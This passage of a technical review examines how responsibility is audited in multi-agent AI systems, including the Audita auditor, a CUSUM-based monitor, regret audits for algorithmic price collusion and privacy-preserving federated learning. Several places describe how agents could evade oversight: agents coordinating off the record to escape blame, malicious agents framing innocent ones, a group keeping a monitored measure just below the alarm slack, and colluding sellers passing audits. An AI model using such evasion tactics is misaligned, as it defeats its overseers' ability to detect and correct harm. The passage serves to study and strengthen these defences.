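Here $X$ is a smallest set of messages whose change would have averted the harm, and $W$ is the set of other messages that must stay the same for that change to avert it. Each agent gets the highest grade of any such $X$ that includes one of its messages. The ambulance case would again give 1, 1/2 and 1/2. A failure to act can also count as a cause if the agent had a duty to act.

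Finally, Audita replays the incident without each proposed cause. It reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.

The verdict separates an agent's *involvement* in the harm from its *breach* of a duty. Suppose a sensor detects a person entering a robot's path, and a supervising agent has a duty to halt the robot but doesn't. The supervisor and the agent that ordered the robot to move both have a degree of 1, because a different choice by either would have prevented the accident. If the order followed all the rules, only the supervisor breached a duty, and Audita's verdict is that only the supervisor is culpable. If an agent breaks a rule without affecting the outcome, the verdict records a breach but no responsibility for the harm.

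This separation protects agents against being framed. A malicious agent could wait for an innocent agent's message, then issue a harmful command that cites it. The harm would not have occurred without that message, so the innocent agent is a cause. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents of this and a related attack, and the victim's degree rose to 1 every time. But Audita never classed the victim as culpable, because the victim had breached no duty, and it identified the attacker in every case.

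If someone deletes messages, Audita reports a range for an agent's degree of responsibility. Suppose two agents gave commands that would each have caused the accident, so each has a degree of 1/2. If one command disappears from the record, the other agent's range becomes 1/2 to 1, because the surviving evidence no longer rules out that it acted alone.

### How well Audita performed

Du and Chen first tested Audita on language-model agents solving school maths problems. A planner assigned the work, three solvers each produced an answer, another agent combined the answers, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers introduced some of the faults deliberately. They measured each method's error as the total difference between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the true ones.

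| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 |
| Changing one action at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

Part of Audita's advantage comes from how Du and Chen defined the true degrees of responsibility, which they calculated from the same ideas of duty and causation that Audita uses. By this standard, a solver and the agent that combined the answers were jointly responsible in 138 of 145 failures, so a judge that names one culprit couldn't give a fully correct verdict in those cases. With the weakest of three language models, the Shapley value also had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111). The results show that Audita applies its own standard accurately, but not that a court or an engineer would choose the same standard.

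When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the causes the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Anyone reporting such a finding therefore has to state which duties they assumed.

The other main test used a simulated facility with robots, and a calculation independent of Audita's code supplied the correct verdicts. In 300 simulated cases without a culprit, Audita assigned no blame. Language-model judges assigned blame in every run, although the prompt told them they could answer "NONE". Audita's result follows partly from its design, because no agent's command led to the harm in these cases and the record was complete. The judges' result is still a strong reason not to expel an agent or fine its owner based on a language model's reading of a log.

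Du and Chen also tested an incomplete record by moving 31% of the agents' coordination to a channel that Audita couldn't record. A total of 0.157 in responsibility was then missing from the verdicts, but no agent received too much blame in any of 1,200 trials. An agent could therefore avoid blame by coordinating off the record, but it wouldn't shift that blame to others. In the Hugging Face attack, Audita would have needed to record the agents' improvised message board as well.

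### What no auditor can establish from the record alone

Du and Chen prove that when agents can make honest mistakes, no test for breach of duty based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. This limit applies to any auditor, human or software, who judges agents only from the record.

A single honest mistake is enough for the proof. Suppose a solver follows all its duties and reasons consistently, but reaches a wrong answer that leads to harm. The test cannot meet both of its requirements, because it must clear the solver for following its duties and also flag it because its wrong output caused harm.

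An auditor could drop the first requirement and treat every harmful wrong answer as a breach, but would then have to solve the problems to identify the wrong answers, unless given the right ones. That would mean checking the maths agents' sums, or working out what a traffic signal that predicted a clear road should have predicted from the data available at the time.

This limit matters when agents drift from a common objective while doing what their training rewards. For example, Audita would find no breach by Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents unless someone had given them a duty concerning prices. Without such a duty, investigators would have to turn to the people who chose the agents' reward and duties.

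### Audita's assumptions and learning agents

Audita's guarantees assume that investigators can rerun the agents exactly, that all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. The first two assumptions are the hardest to maintain when agents keep learning.

Even with the old policy and the random seeds, an exact rerun needs close control of the computer. Du and Chen had to run their replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because running several together changed the rounding.

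Removing a past message is also difficult because the message may have affected later learning. Suppose the investigator removes a message that junction 7 received at 17:50. Junction 7 updated its policy 24 times between then and 17:54, and removing the message could change every update. A replay with the recorded policies would show only the message's direct effect. To include its effect through learning, the investigator would have to repeat the updates too, along with those of any other junctions that the change affected.

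If an exact rerun isn't possible, Audita repeats the incident many times with and without the proposed cause. For a chosen error rate $\alpha$ and $n$ runs of each version, the observed frequency of harm has to fall by the set amount plus

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With an error rate of 5%, this extra fall is about 30 percentage points for 100 runs of each version and about 9 for 1,000 runs. An agent whose action raised the risk of an accident by five percentage points would probably go undetected in either case.

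Learning agents also influence each other without messages, through traffic queues, market prices or shared training data. One could extend the record to training by treating each federated learning update as a message that cites the model it started from. But each version of the model depends on all earlier updates, so the citations behind a harmful model would lead back to every participant in every earlier round. Audita's exact search would be too slow for that many possible causes. It took 0.92 seconds with eight and 62.1 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each one added. At that rate, 30 would take about 47 days.

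Learning has less effect on the assumption about keys. Signatures would have helped in the Hugging Face inquiry, where any agent could post under any name. But agents that can break into other computers may also be able to steal keys, so owners would have to store keys where no agent can reach them.

Audita also requires a harm that begins at a definite moment, such as an injury. It wouldn't cover losses that build up gradually, as when ten cars crowd onto the same road every morning or two firms' prices rise slowly over a year, unless someone set a threshold in advance, such as a maximum price.

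Du and Chen have tested Audita only in software, not on physical robots or in a working business. They based the simulated accidents on 42 public records of accidents with robots. None of these accidents had two causes that would each have been enough alone, so the cases that most clearly favour graded responsibility come from legal and philosophical theory. Du and Chen derived the attacks in the tests from Audita's own theorems, and they leave attackers who break its assumptions for future work. The language models' parameters stayed fixed, so the tests provide no direct evidence about agents that learn.

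## Detecting harmful group behaviour while the agents are still learning

Audita doesn't cover harm that builds up gradually. Detecting that kind of harm requires a monitor that compares the group's current behaviour with a baseline and raises an alarm while there is still time to act. The Adaptive Accountability Framework combines such a monitor with a ledger, a way of assigning responsibility and automatic corrections. Alqithami (2025) first presented it in October, in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, and a revised paper with a new evaluation followed in December.

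### Short records in a shared ledger

After each step, an agent's software hashes what the agent observed and what it did. It puts the two 16-byte hashes into a 40-byte record with the time, the agent's identity and its reward. Neighbouring agents pass the record on until it reaches a server. The servers add the records to a Merkle tree and sign its root every 256 steps, or about every 43 minutes for traffic signals that act every ten seconds.

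The ledger holds only fingerprints of the lane counts, so an auditor still needs the owner's copy of the counts. The ledger may also have gaps, because the software sends at most two records per step over each link and drops some of the excess.

Alqithami puts the ledger's size at about 492 MB for 100 agents over a million steps. But the records alone would take

$$100 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 40\ \text{bytes} = 4\ \text{GB}$$

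The paper's formula adds up to 64 influence links per step, which brings the total to about 6.6 GB. The stated figure fits that formula only if each entry takes three bytes instead of 40, so it is probably an arithmetic error. An ordinary server can store 6.6 GB, so the design is still practical. The simulations couldn't have exposed the mistake, because they used an event log without the cryptography.

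### Links that show prediction

To work out who influenced whom, the servers run *Granger tests*, which check whether one series of events helps to predict another. For two junctions, one model would predict junction 8's queue from that queue's own past, and a second model would use junction 7's past as well. If the models' squared errors add up to $E_1$ and $E_2$, the test calculates

$$F = \frac{(E_1 - E_2)/m}{E_2/d}$$

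Here $m$ is the number of past values that the second model adds, and $d$ is the number of observations minus the number of coefficients in that model. With $E_1 = 100$, $E_2 = 60$, $m = 8$ and $d = 80$, $F$ is about 6.7. The servers record a link from junction 7 to junction 8 if $F$ exceeds a threshold.

One variable can predict another well without causing it. Suppose a football crowd leaves a stadium by two separate roads and reaches junction 7 a minute before junction 8. Junction 7's queue then predicts junction 8's well, although no car passes from one to the other and a longer green at junction 7 would not affect junction 8. The test can also miss a real cause. If junction 8 lengthens its green by just enough to absorb every wave of cars from junction 7, its queue stays constant, so there is no variation for junction 7's queue to predict.

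Alqithami uses the test as an approximation because the supervisor can't run the necessary experiments on a working system. The paper also gives a limit on the number of false links, but this covers only links from chance patterns between unrelated events, not those from a common cause such as the stadium. The reward is also the only measurement in the 40-byte record that such a test could use, because hashing scrambles the observation and the action.

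The framework then follows the links backwards from a harmful event and weights each path by multiplying 0.8 for every link. If junction 7's action is one link away and junction 8's is two, the weights are 0.8 and 0.64, and the junctions get 56% and 44% of the responsibility. Unlike Shapley shares, these percentages don't depend on what would have happened if a junction had acted differently. One false link is enough to assign responsibility to a junction that had no influence.

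### An alarm that adds up small excesses

The change detector tracks a number $Z$ that measures how badly the group is behaving. Alqithami suggests the inequality of the agents' rewards, the amount by which a queue exceeds its planned capacity, or, for collusion, how much one agent's actions reveal about another's. At each step, the detector updates a running total:

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\ S + Z - \mu_0 - \delta)$$

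Here $\mu_0$ is the baseline, the average of $Z$ in normal operation, and $\delta$ is slack for ordinary variation. When $S$ reaches a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets $S$ to 0. This is called a CUSUM test, and E. S. Page published the original version in 1954.

Suppose the baseline is 0.2, the slack 0.05 and the threshold 0.5. If $Z$ rises to 0.35 and stays there, $S$ grows by 0.10 a step and reaches the threshold at the fifth step. If $Z$ stays at 0.24, each step would subtract 0.01, so $S$ stays at 0 and there is no alarm. A single faulty reading of 0.60 adds 0.35 to $S$, which gradually falls back to 0 once the readings return to normal.

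A malicious group that knew these settings could hold $Z$ at 0.24 forever. The detector would also miss any harm already present when the designer measured the baseline, such as ten cars crowding onto the same road since the first morning.

The framework adjusts the threshold over time so that alarms occur at a target rate, which is 5% of steps in the paper. This works badly when a problem persists. If $Z$ stays at 0.35, the alarm sounds at every fifth step, or 20% of the time, so the threshold rises until it reaches about 2.0, where the alarm sounds at every twentieth step. A new problem of the same size would then take 20 steps to detect instead of five. A 5% rate is also far too high for a town, because with a step every ten seconds it would mean about 432 false alarms a day.

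### From penalties to blocked actions

After an alarm, a supervising program adds up each agent's responsibility over the last 25 steps and intervenes with the agents that have the highest totals. It first reduces each of these agents' rewards for 25 steps, in proportion to the agent's responsibility. If an agent has already had two penalties within 100 seconds, the supervisor adds a small network to that agent's policy to block actions that break the norm. If it detects possible collusion, it weakens the communication link between the agents involved. For example, if two agents are 60% and 40% responsible, the link loses 24% of its weight. If several separate alarms occur within 300 seconds, the supervisor freezes all learning and alerts a human operator.

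The penalties are weakest when many agents contribute to the harm. The agents' shares of responsibility add up to 100%, so ten equally responsible agents each get a tenth of the full penalty. Weakening a communication link also doesn't reduce influence that passes through traffic or market prices.

The supervisor is a central function, even though Alqithami proposes running it as several copies that each handle part of the ledger. The copies keep the system running if one crashes, but somebody still has to choose the norms for all of them, and the supervisor needs the power to change any agent's reward or policy. A city that owns all its traffic signals could give it that power, but rival firms would be unlikely to let it change their pricing agents.

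### What the simulations found

The December paper reports 87,480 simulated runs of two games. In one game, agents request shares of a limited resource, and an agent breaks the norm if it takes close to the maximum. In the other, agents pay into a common fund, and the norm sets a minimum contribution. Each run had 10, 50 or 100 agents and lasted 2,000 steps. In two-thirds of the runs, 5% or 10% of the agents turned malicious at step 200.

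Each of the nine methods, including the full framework, had 9,720 runs. In 96% of the 324 combinations of settings, the framework led to a smaller share of norm-breaking interactions than ordinary training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The median relative reduction was 11.9%, and the agents' total reward hardly changed.

The table shows the share of interactions that broke the norm in the resource game, without malicious agents.

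| Method | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Reward penalties only | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| Policy patches only | 41.1% | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| Framework without attribution | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Full framework | 41.1% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Fixed guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the patches. The penalties made no useful difference, although the paper's conclusion describes them as sufficient. Without attribution, the framework did no better than PPO.

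The fixed guard, a simple rule that blocks every forbidden action, also produced the highest total reward. A designer who can recognise a violation from a single action should therefore just block that action. The framework would be more useful for harms that can't be recognised from a single action, such as collusion, but both games define violations by single actions.

The October paper claims that interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of tested configurations. The December results support a weaker claim, since more than 60% of interactions in groups of 50 or 100 agents still broke the norm. The benefit also shrank in larger groups. With 500 agents, the relative reduction was 1.5% without malicious agents and 4.1% when 5% were malicious.

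In runs with malicious agents, detection took a median of 71 steps, and the middle half of detection times ranged from 39 to 177 steps. For traffic signals that act every ten seconds, 71 steps take about 12 minutes, by which time most of an ambulance's delay would already have occurred.

With 10% malicious agents, attribution accuracy was 0.97, meaning that the agent at the top of the list was almost always malicious. A random guess would be right one time in ten. The figure covers only the top-ranked agent, so it doesn't show whether the framework would find all ten malicious agents in a group of 100. It also leaves out cases in which the framework produced no score. The malicious agents all began attacking at a fixed moment, which makes them easier to detect than honest learners that drift gradually, and when the whole group drifts there may be no single culprit.

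### A guarantee with a weak condition

Alqithami also states a theorem that limits the long-run share of interactions that break a norm to

$$\eta^\star = \frac{\alpha H}{\lambda H - g}$$

where $\alpha$ is the target alarm rate, $H$ is the number of steps that a penalty lasts, $\lambda$ is the penalty per step and $g$ is the most that malicious agents can gain per step. The theorem requires $\lambda H$ to be greater than $g$. The paper summarises the result as a share "strictly below one", which a group that broke the norm 99% of the time would satisfy.

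The formula doesn't always guarantee even that much. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $H = 25$ and $g = 1$, a penalty of 0.2 per step gives a limit of 31%. A penalty of 0.05 also meets the requirement, since $25 \times 0.05 = 1.25 > 1$, but it gives a limit of 500%, which has no effect.

Even the 31% is doubtful, because the requirement compares the total penalty over 25 steps with the gain from one step. An agent penalised 0.2 per step loses 5 in total but can gain up to 25 by breaking the norm at every step, so it has no reason to stop. A penalty greater than the gain at every step would remove this incentive. Alqithami writes at one point that the design has such a penalty, but the theorem doesn't require it. A Byzantine agent might also ignore its reward, in which case only a patch or a guard would stop it.

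The theorem also assumes that policies change less and less over time, so it does not cover an agent that keeps learning at a constant rate or receives a new policy from its manufacturer.

### Auditing one seller through its regret

Rival firms are unlikely to accept a common supervisor or pool their records. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that needs data from only one seller. The audit measures the seller's *regret*, the extra profit it could have made by consistently replacing some of its prices with others, for example by always charging 0.50 instead of 0.60.

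If the seller charged $p_t$ in round $t$, its average regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[u_t\bigl(\sigma(p_t)\bigr) - u_t(p_t)\Bigr], \qquad u_t(p) = (p-c)\,x_t(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a rule that replaces each price with one the auditor chooses, $c$ is the cost of one unit, and $x_t(p)$ is the amount the seller would have sold at price $p$ if its competitors' prices had stayed the same. This kind of regret is called *calibrated regret* or *swap regret*.

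In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) simulate a market with two sellers whose costs are 0.10 and 0.20. In each round, one buyer values each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the better bargain if either product is worth its price. The competitive prices are 0.50 and 0.55, but Q-learning agents usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65. At those prices, the first seller sells to 33.9% of buyers and earns 0.1694 per round. If it cut its price to 0.50, it would sell to 43.9% and earn 0.1755, so its regret, the extra profit it could have earned, is about 0.006 per round.

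Both sellers earn more at the higher prices than at competitive ones, but either could gain in the short run by undercutting the other. A seller that keeps passing up this gain is either cooperating or bad at setting prices. Hartline and colleagues accept that both kinds of seller would fail their audit, because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain and a firm has little reason to use a bad one.

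A weaker measure, *best-in-hindsight regret*, compares the seller's profit only with what it would have earned from one fixed price. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its competitor. No single price would have earned it more, so it passes the weaker test. But charging 0.60 instead of 0.66 would have earned it more, so its calibrated regret is positive.

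*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also recommends calibrated regret as the standard for regulators, although it mentions the weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, as an option. The 2025 paper gives a strong reason to avoid the weaker measure. It constructs a market in which one seller manipulates another's learning algorithm into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds, even though both sellers have almost no best-in-hindsight regret.

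### How much data the test needs

The auditor can see what the seller sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. The audit therefore relies on the random price changes that learning agents make anyway. In each round, the seller records its price, its sales and its probability of choosing each price. If it charges 0.50 with a probability of 5%, it will do so in about 50 of 1,000 rounds. If it makes 22 sales in those rounds, the auditor divides 22 by 0.05 and then by 1,000 to estimate that it would have sold to 44% of buyers at that price.

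The auditor uses such estimates to find the best replacement for each price, then adds up the gains to get the seller's regret. If the seller's cost is uncertain, the auditor uses the cost within a plausible range that gives the lowest regret. The seller passes if the regret plus a margin of error is no more than twice a target.

The seller's policy can change from round to round, because the record includes the probabilities used in each round. The test therefore suits learning agents much better than methods that assume fixed behaviour. But the auditor must be able to trust the recorded probabilities, so Hartline and colleagues suggest that sellers use cryptography to prove that they drew their prices from those probabilities.

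The 2024 version requires a seller to try every price with some minimum probability. The 2025 version drops this requirement but assumes the worst about prices the seller never tries. If a seller charges 0.50 and never 0.55, the auditor assumes it would have sold just as much at 0.55. A seller that always charges the same price will therefore normally fail the audit, because its data don't rule out that a much higher price would have sold equally well.

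The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

$$T = 2\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)^2\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, $r$ the target regret, $\pi$ the smallest probability with which the seller tries a price, and $\alpha$ the accepted chance of error. With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.05, a smallest probability of 1% and a 5% chance of error, $T$ is about 6.8 billion. A market with 1,000 rounds a second would produce that many in 78 days, but a shop that changed its price every hour would need more than 770,000 years. Detecting the regret of 0.006 in the simulated market would take far more data still, because halving the target quadruples the number of rounds.

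This formula gives a number of rounds that is always enough, but fewer may be enough in practice. Hartline and colleagues obtained useful estimates from a simulation of a million rounds. But the formal margin of error for that simulation would be about 150, in a market where no price exceeds 0.95, so every seller would fail the formal test. Hartline and colleagues describe the large amount of data needed as a limitation and consider the method more suitable for online markets with very frequent sales.

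### What a pass leaves open

If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero, the market approaches a *correlated equilibrium*. No seller can then raise its profit in a single round by changing its price, given what its own price reveals about market conditions. This rules out high prices that sellers maintain by threatening to punish price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues' agents did, because a seller could raise its profit in that round by undercutting the others. Prices can still be well above cost. In the simulated market, for example, the first seller's competitive price is five times its cost.

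The regulator learns much less about the market from one seller's pass. The pass shows that the seller responded well to the conditions it faced, but a competitor may have created those conditions by keeping its own price high. This manipulation would leave the competitor with high regret, so the regulator has to audit every seller, though it can do so one at a time.

A pass also applies only to the audited period. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and an honest one, and it lands on the honest one, Hartline and colleagues would let the seller pass. They argue that an auditor can't do better using only observable data.

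Uncertainty about a seller's costs is a larger weakness in the test. The first seller's price of 0.60 is too high for its true cost of 0.10, but it would be the best available response for a seller with a cost of 0.25. In the simulation, the estimated regret was about 0.012 at the true cost and only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. A regulator that failed sellers with an estimated regret above 0.006 would catch this seller only if it could rule out the higher costs. When a firm buys its pricing software from another company, Hartline and colleagues suggest requiring the software to log the cost the firm entered. A seller could also pass the test by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

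*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes a coalition that escapes this kind of audit. Each member's prices, viewed alone, have the same distribution as in a competitive market, so a test of one member's price level would flag it no more often than an honest seller. A regret audit also fails, because any threshold loose enough to pass honest sellers in a noisy market also passes the coalition. The paper estimates that five members could take between 4.6% and 10.6% of sellers' revenue, depending on how much ordinary noise the audit must tolerate.

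To find such a coalition, an investigator would have to compare the sellers with each other, as one of Alqithami's measures does. But honest sellers' prices also move together. Hotels in a business district all charge more during the week, when demand is higher, and Hartline and colleagues argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid this. The investigator would therefore also need demand data to check whether the prices move together more closely than demand can explain.

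## Privacy and local autonomy against traceability

Like most of the methods described so far, comparing rival sellers requires someone to read records that belong to several owners. Owners often refuse to share them, and some of their reasons are good.

### Why owners keep their data to themselves

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, argue that healthcare and finance have to protect personal records at every stage of training, including from the central server. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, link the interest in federated learning to laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They list several uses of federated learning, including Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

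Sending updates instead of records doesn't fully protect the data, because an update can reveal the record behind it. For example, suppose a linear model predicts a test result from a patient's age and daily number of tablets. If the prediction is 2 too high for a patient aged 70 who takes three tablets, the slope of the loss is 2 × 70 = 140 for the age parameter, 2 × 3 = 6 for the tablet parameter and 2 for the constant term. Anyone who sees these numbers can divide the first two by the third to get 70 and 3. Averaging over many patients makes individual records harder to recover, but a log of updates can still contain private data.

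A seller's log could also reveal trade secrets, such as its costs and how it responds to price cuts. Sharing the log with competitors might harm buyers too, since Keppo and colleagues found that pricing agents set lower prices when one agent had less access to the other's past prices.

Bandwidth is a good reason to keep raw observations local, but a weak reason not to log decisions. If 1,000 junctions each streamed video from four cameras at 5 megabits a second per camera, the centre would receive 20 gigabits a second. A 100-byte record from each junction every ten seconds would add up to only 80 kilobits a second. The need for fast decisions is also a weak reason not to log them. A robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 10 centimetres while it waits 50 milliseconds for a central server's approval, but it can act without waiting and send the log afterwards.

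A central store also creates a single target. One theft, or one dishonest employee, could expose every owner's records at once.

### Secure aggregation with three participants

Secure aggregation lets a server sum updates that it can't read. Suppose three hospitals want to send updates of 2, 3 and 40. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The masks are 63 for hospitals 1 and 2, 18 for hospitals 1 and 3, and 71 for hospitals 2 and 3. All arithmetic is modulo 100, which keeps only the remainder after division by 100, so −49 becomes 51.

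| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | + 63 + 18 | 83 |
| 2 | 3 | − 63 + 71 | 11 |
| 3 | 40 | − 18 − 71 | 51 |

The numbers sent add up to 145, or 45 modulo 100, which is the correct total because the masks cancel out. But the server can't detect that one update is far larger than the others, because updates of 15, 15 and 15 with different masks would have produced the same three messages. The server therefore can't use robust averaging, such as taking the median, which requires the separate updates.

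The protection depends on the other participants. Hospitals 1 and 2 can together find hospital 3's update by subtracting their own from the total. If hospital 3 drops out after agreeing on its masks, the first two messages add up to 94, and the other hospitals have to reveal those masks, 18 and 71, before the server can calculate the correct total of 5. A practical protocol then has to prevent the server from using the same masks to recover hospital 3's update if its message of 51 arrives late, since 51 + 18 + 71 is 140, or 40 modulo 100.

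An inquiry could use the same calculation to recover hospital 3's update without its help, if the server keeps signed copies of the messages and hospitals 1 and 2 keep their masks. But hospital 1 could falsely claim that its mask was 8, which would make hospital 3's update look like 30, so the hospitals would need to record fingerprints of their masks beforehand.

A participant can also spoil the total by using a wrong mask. If hospital 3 subtracts 19 instead of 18, the total comes to 44, and nothing shows who caused the error. *Armadillo* (2025) presents a single-server protocol that withstands such disruption as long as the share of dishonest participants does not exceed a set limit.

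### Proving that a hidden update is small

A participant can show that its update is within a limit without revealing the update. The participant first sends a *commitment*, a number that fixes the update but hides it. In a toy version, it commits to an update $w$ by choosing a random number $o$ and sending the remainder of $2^w \times 3^o$ after division by 23. With an update of 2 and a random number of 5, hospital 1 sends 6. The server can't work out the update from the 6, because an update of 3 with a random number of 9 gives the same result. With such small numbers, hospital 1 could also find the second pair and later claim that its update was 3. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second pair with the much larger numbers in real systems.

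To prove that its update is below 8, hospital 1 can commit to three binary digits, then prove that each is 0 or 1 and that together they represent the update. Updates of 2 and 3 are 010 and 011 in binary. Hospital 3 couldn't produce a valid proof, because its update of 40 is 101000, which needs six digits. This is a *zero-knowledge proof*, from which the server learns only that the update is below 8.

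*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) requires a commitment to every parameter of a rescaled update and another to the update's original length. The proofs also cover the session's identity and the training round, so a participant can't reuse an old proof.

Proofs for large models can use a lot of bandwidth. In *RoFL* (2021), a participant with 262,000 parameters had to send 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update, to prove that the update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared parameters) was within a limit. Proving that each parameter was within a limit took 51 MB, or 48 times the plain size.

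Checking only a random sample of parameters reduces the cost of the second proof. *RoFL* assumes that a successful attack has to exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of the parameters, and accepts a chance of $10^{-8}$ that the check will miss it. The sample size $k$ then has to satisfy

$$0.995^k \le 10^{-8}$$

which gives about 3,675 parameters, or 1.4% of the model. The assumption matters, because an attacker who needed only 100 oversized parameters would escape about 24% of the time.

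*PINE* (2023) divides trust between servers. Hospital 3 could split its 40 at random into 72 and 68, which add up to 40 modulo 100, and send one part to each of two servers. Either part alone reveals nothing. Each server adds up the parts it holds, and the servers combine only their totals. They also check that the sum of the squares of each update's parameters is within a limit. A simple check modulo 100 would fail here, because $40^2 = 1{,}600$ becomes 0, which would pass any limit. *PINE* therefore includes a test for this wraparound. The servers learn the total and whether each update was valid, as long as they don't collude. *PRECAD* (2021) had already used two servers to check that participants had scaled down large updates.

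*PINE* cites evidence that limiting the length of updates stops many realistic attacks. However, a length limit can't distinguish an update of 2 from an update of −2, which pushes the model the opposite way. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a zero-knowledge check on an update's direction, but an honest hospital with unusual patients might fail this check.

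Comparing hidden updates with each other is harder. *ByzSFL* (2025) describes Krum, a rule that scores each update by its distance from the others. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) points out that cryptographic methods handle sums efficiently but often need far more computation for medians and nearest neighbours. Adding a check can also weaken the privacy guarantee. *Armadillo* notes that some earlier protocols have no security proof covering their input checks.

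In an inquiry, investigators can use these proofs to identify whose update failed and in which round. For an accepted update, the proofs show only that it met the limit.

### Trusted hardware that participants audit

A processor with a *trusted execution environment* can run a program in an *enclave*, a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't read or change. The processor signs a statement identifying the program, and participants check it before sending their data. An enclave could decrypt the updates of 2, 3 and 40, take their median and release only the result. Participants then have to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of the server's operator.

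The operator still decides when the enclave runs, which messages reach it and which saved state it loads after a restart. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) show in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* that this control can expose individual updates even when the enclave adds noise to the totals. Suppose the total in one round is 45 and the noise is 7, so the enclave releases 52. The operator restarts the enclave from the earlier state and replaces hospital 3 with an accomplice who sends 0. The enclave adds the same noise and releases 12. The operator subtracts 12 from 52 to get hospital 3's update, 40.

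Takagi and Hasegawa prevent this by having randomly chosen participants audit the server in every round. The enclave signs a statement containing fingerprints of the round's settings and of the history so far. Each auditor checks that the right program produced the statement, then signs it unless the auditor has already signed a different continuation of the same history. The enclave releases a result only if enough auditors have signed.

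If 10% of participants are corrupt and 10% drop out, about 129 auditors per round are enough to keep the chance of a successful attack to $10^{-8}$ over 10,000 rounds with ten million participants. For example, each round could require signatures from 86 auditors. Two versions of the same round would then need 172 signatures. Since honest auditors sign only one version, at least 43 corrupt auditors would have to sign both. A random draw of 129 would include about 13 corrupt auditors on average, and would include 43 or more only about five times in 10 trillion.

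Each auditor receives 5,038 bytes and returns 64. Only about one participant in eight would ever have to audit during the 10,000 rounds, so the burden is small. The operator sees the noisy totals and keeps a chain of signed statements that records who was selected for each round. An inquiry could use this chain to find out which hospitals the enclave had selected, but not what they sent.

The guarantee assumes that the hardware works as promised. It does not cover side-channel attacks, which infer an enclave's secrets from effects such as its timing or power use. The auditors check only the server's behaviour, so a corrupt participant can still send a harmful update.

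An operator could also block some participants' messages before they reach the enclave. Wu and colleagues simulated this with 100 participants training an image classifier, 30 of whom had pictures of trucks. When the server excluded 25 of those 30, the model became poor at recognising trucks. Their remedy uses several servers with enclaves, which keep a shared ledger. The leading server must receive messages from a minimum number of the others before it combines the updates, so it can't exclude updates on its own. They tested the system on 50 cloud machines in three data centres, with up to 3,400 participants, and report performance similar to a single enclave's.

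### VeilFL: counting faults before revealing a name

Some participants want to hide even the fact that they took part. If the servers reject three anonymous updates, they can't tell whether three participants each made one mistake or one participant keeps breaking the rules. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish these cases without immediately revealing anyone's name.

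Each participant registers with an issuer and receives a credential linked to a secret number $u$. In every round, the participant raises that round's public base to the power of $u$ to get a pseudonym. In a toy version modulo 23 with $u = 3$, a round with base 2 gives the pseudonym 8, and a round with base 3 gives 27, which is 4 modulo 23. A participant who submits twice in the first round uses 8 both times, so the servers notice the duplicate. With the large numbers in the real system, nobody can connect the pseudonyms from different rounds. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the participant has a valid credential and used the secret linked to it.

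Two servers check the hidden update with *PINE*. If they reject it, or if someone submits twice, both servers sign a fault record for a public log. A tracing committee then decrypts the *tracing handle* sent with the submission. The handle is a fixed base raised to the power of $u$, so a participant's handle stays the same in every round. For example, with a base of 4 and $u = 3$, the handle is 64, or 18 modulo 23. Faults can be counted in the log under handle 18, but the issuer's directory lists participants under different numbers.

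A second committee converts the handle into a directory number only after a set number of faults, by raising the handle to its own secret power. If that power is 5, the result is $18^5$, or 3 modulo 23, and the issuer looks up who registered under 3. A participant's accepted updates remain unlinkable even after the committees have identified that participant for faults.

Creating a submission took a median of 2.11 milliseconds and verifying it took 3.01 milliseconds, or 1.86 in batches of 1,000. VeilFL added 1,248 bytes to each submission. Each opening stage took less than 4.3 milliseconds, even when it needed five members of a nine-member committee. These times come from one laptop-class processor and exclude network delays and the *PINE* check, so the full system would be slower.

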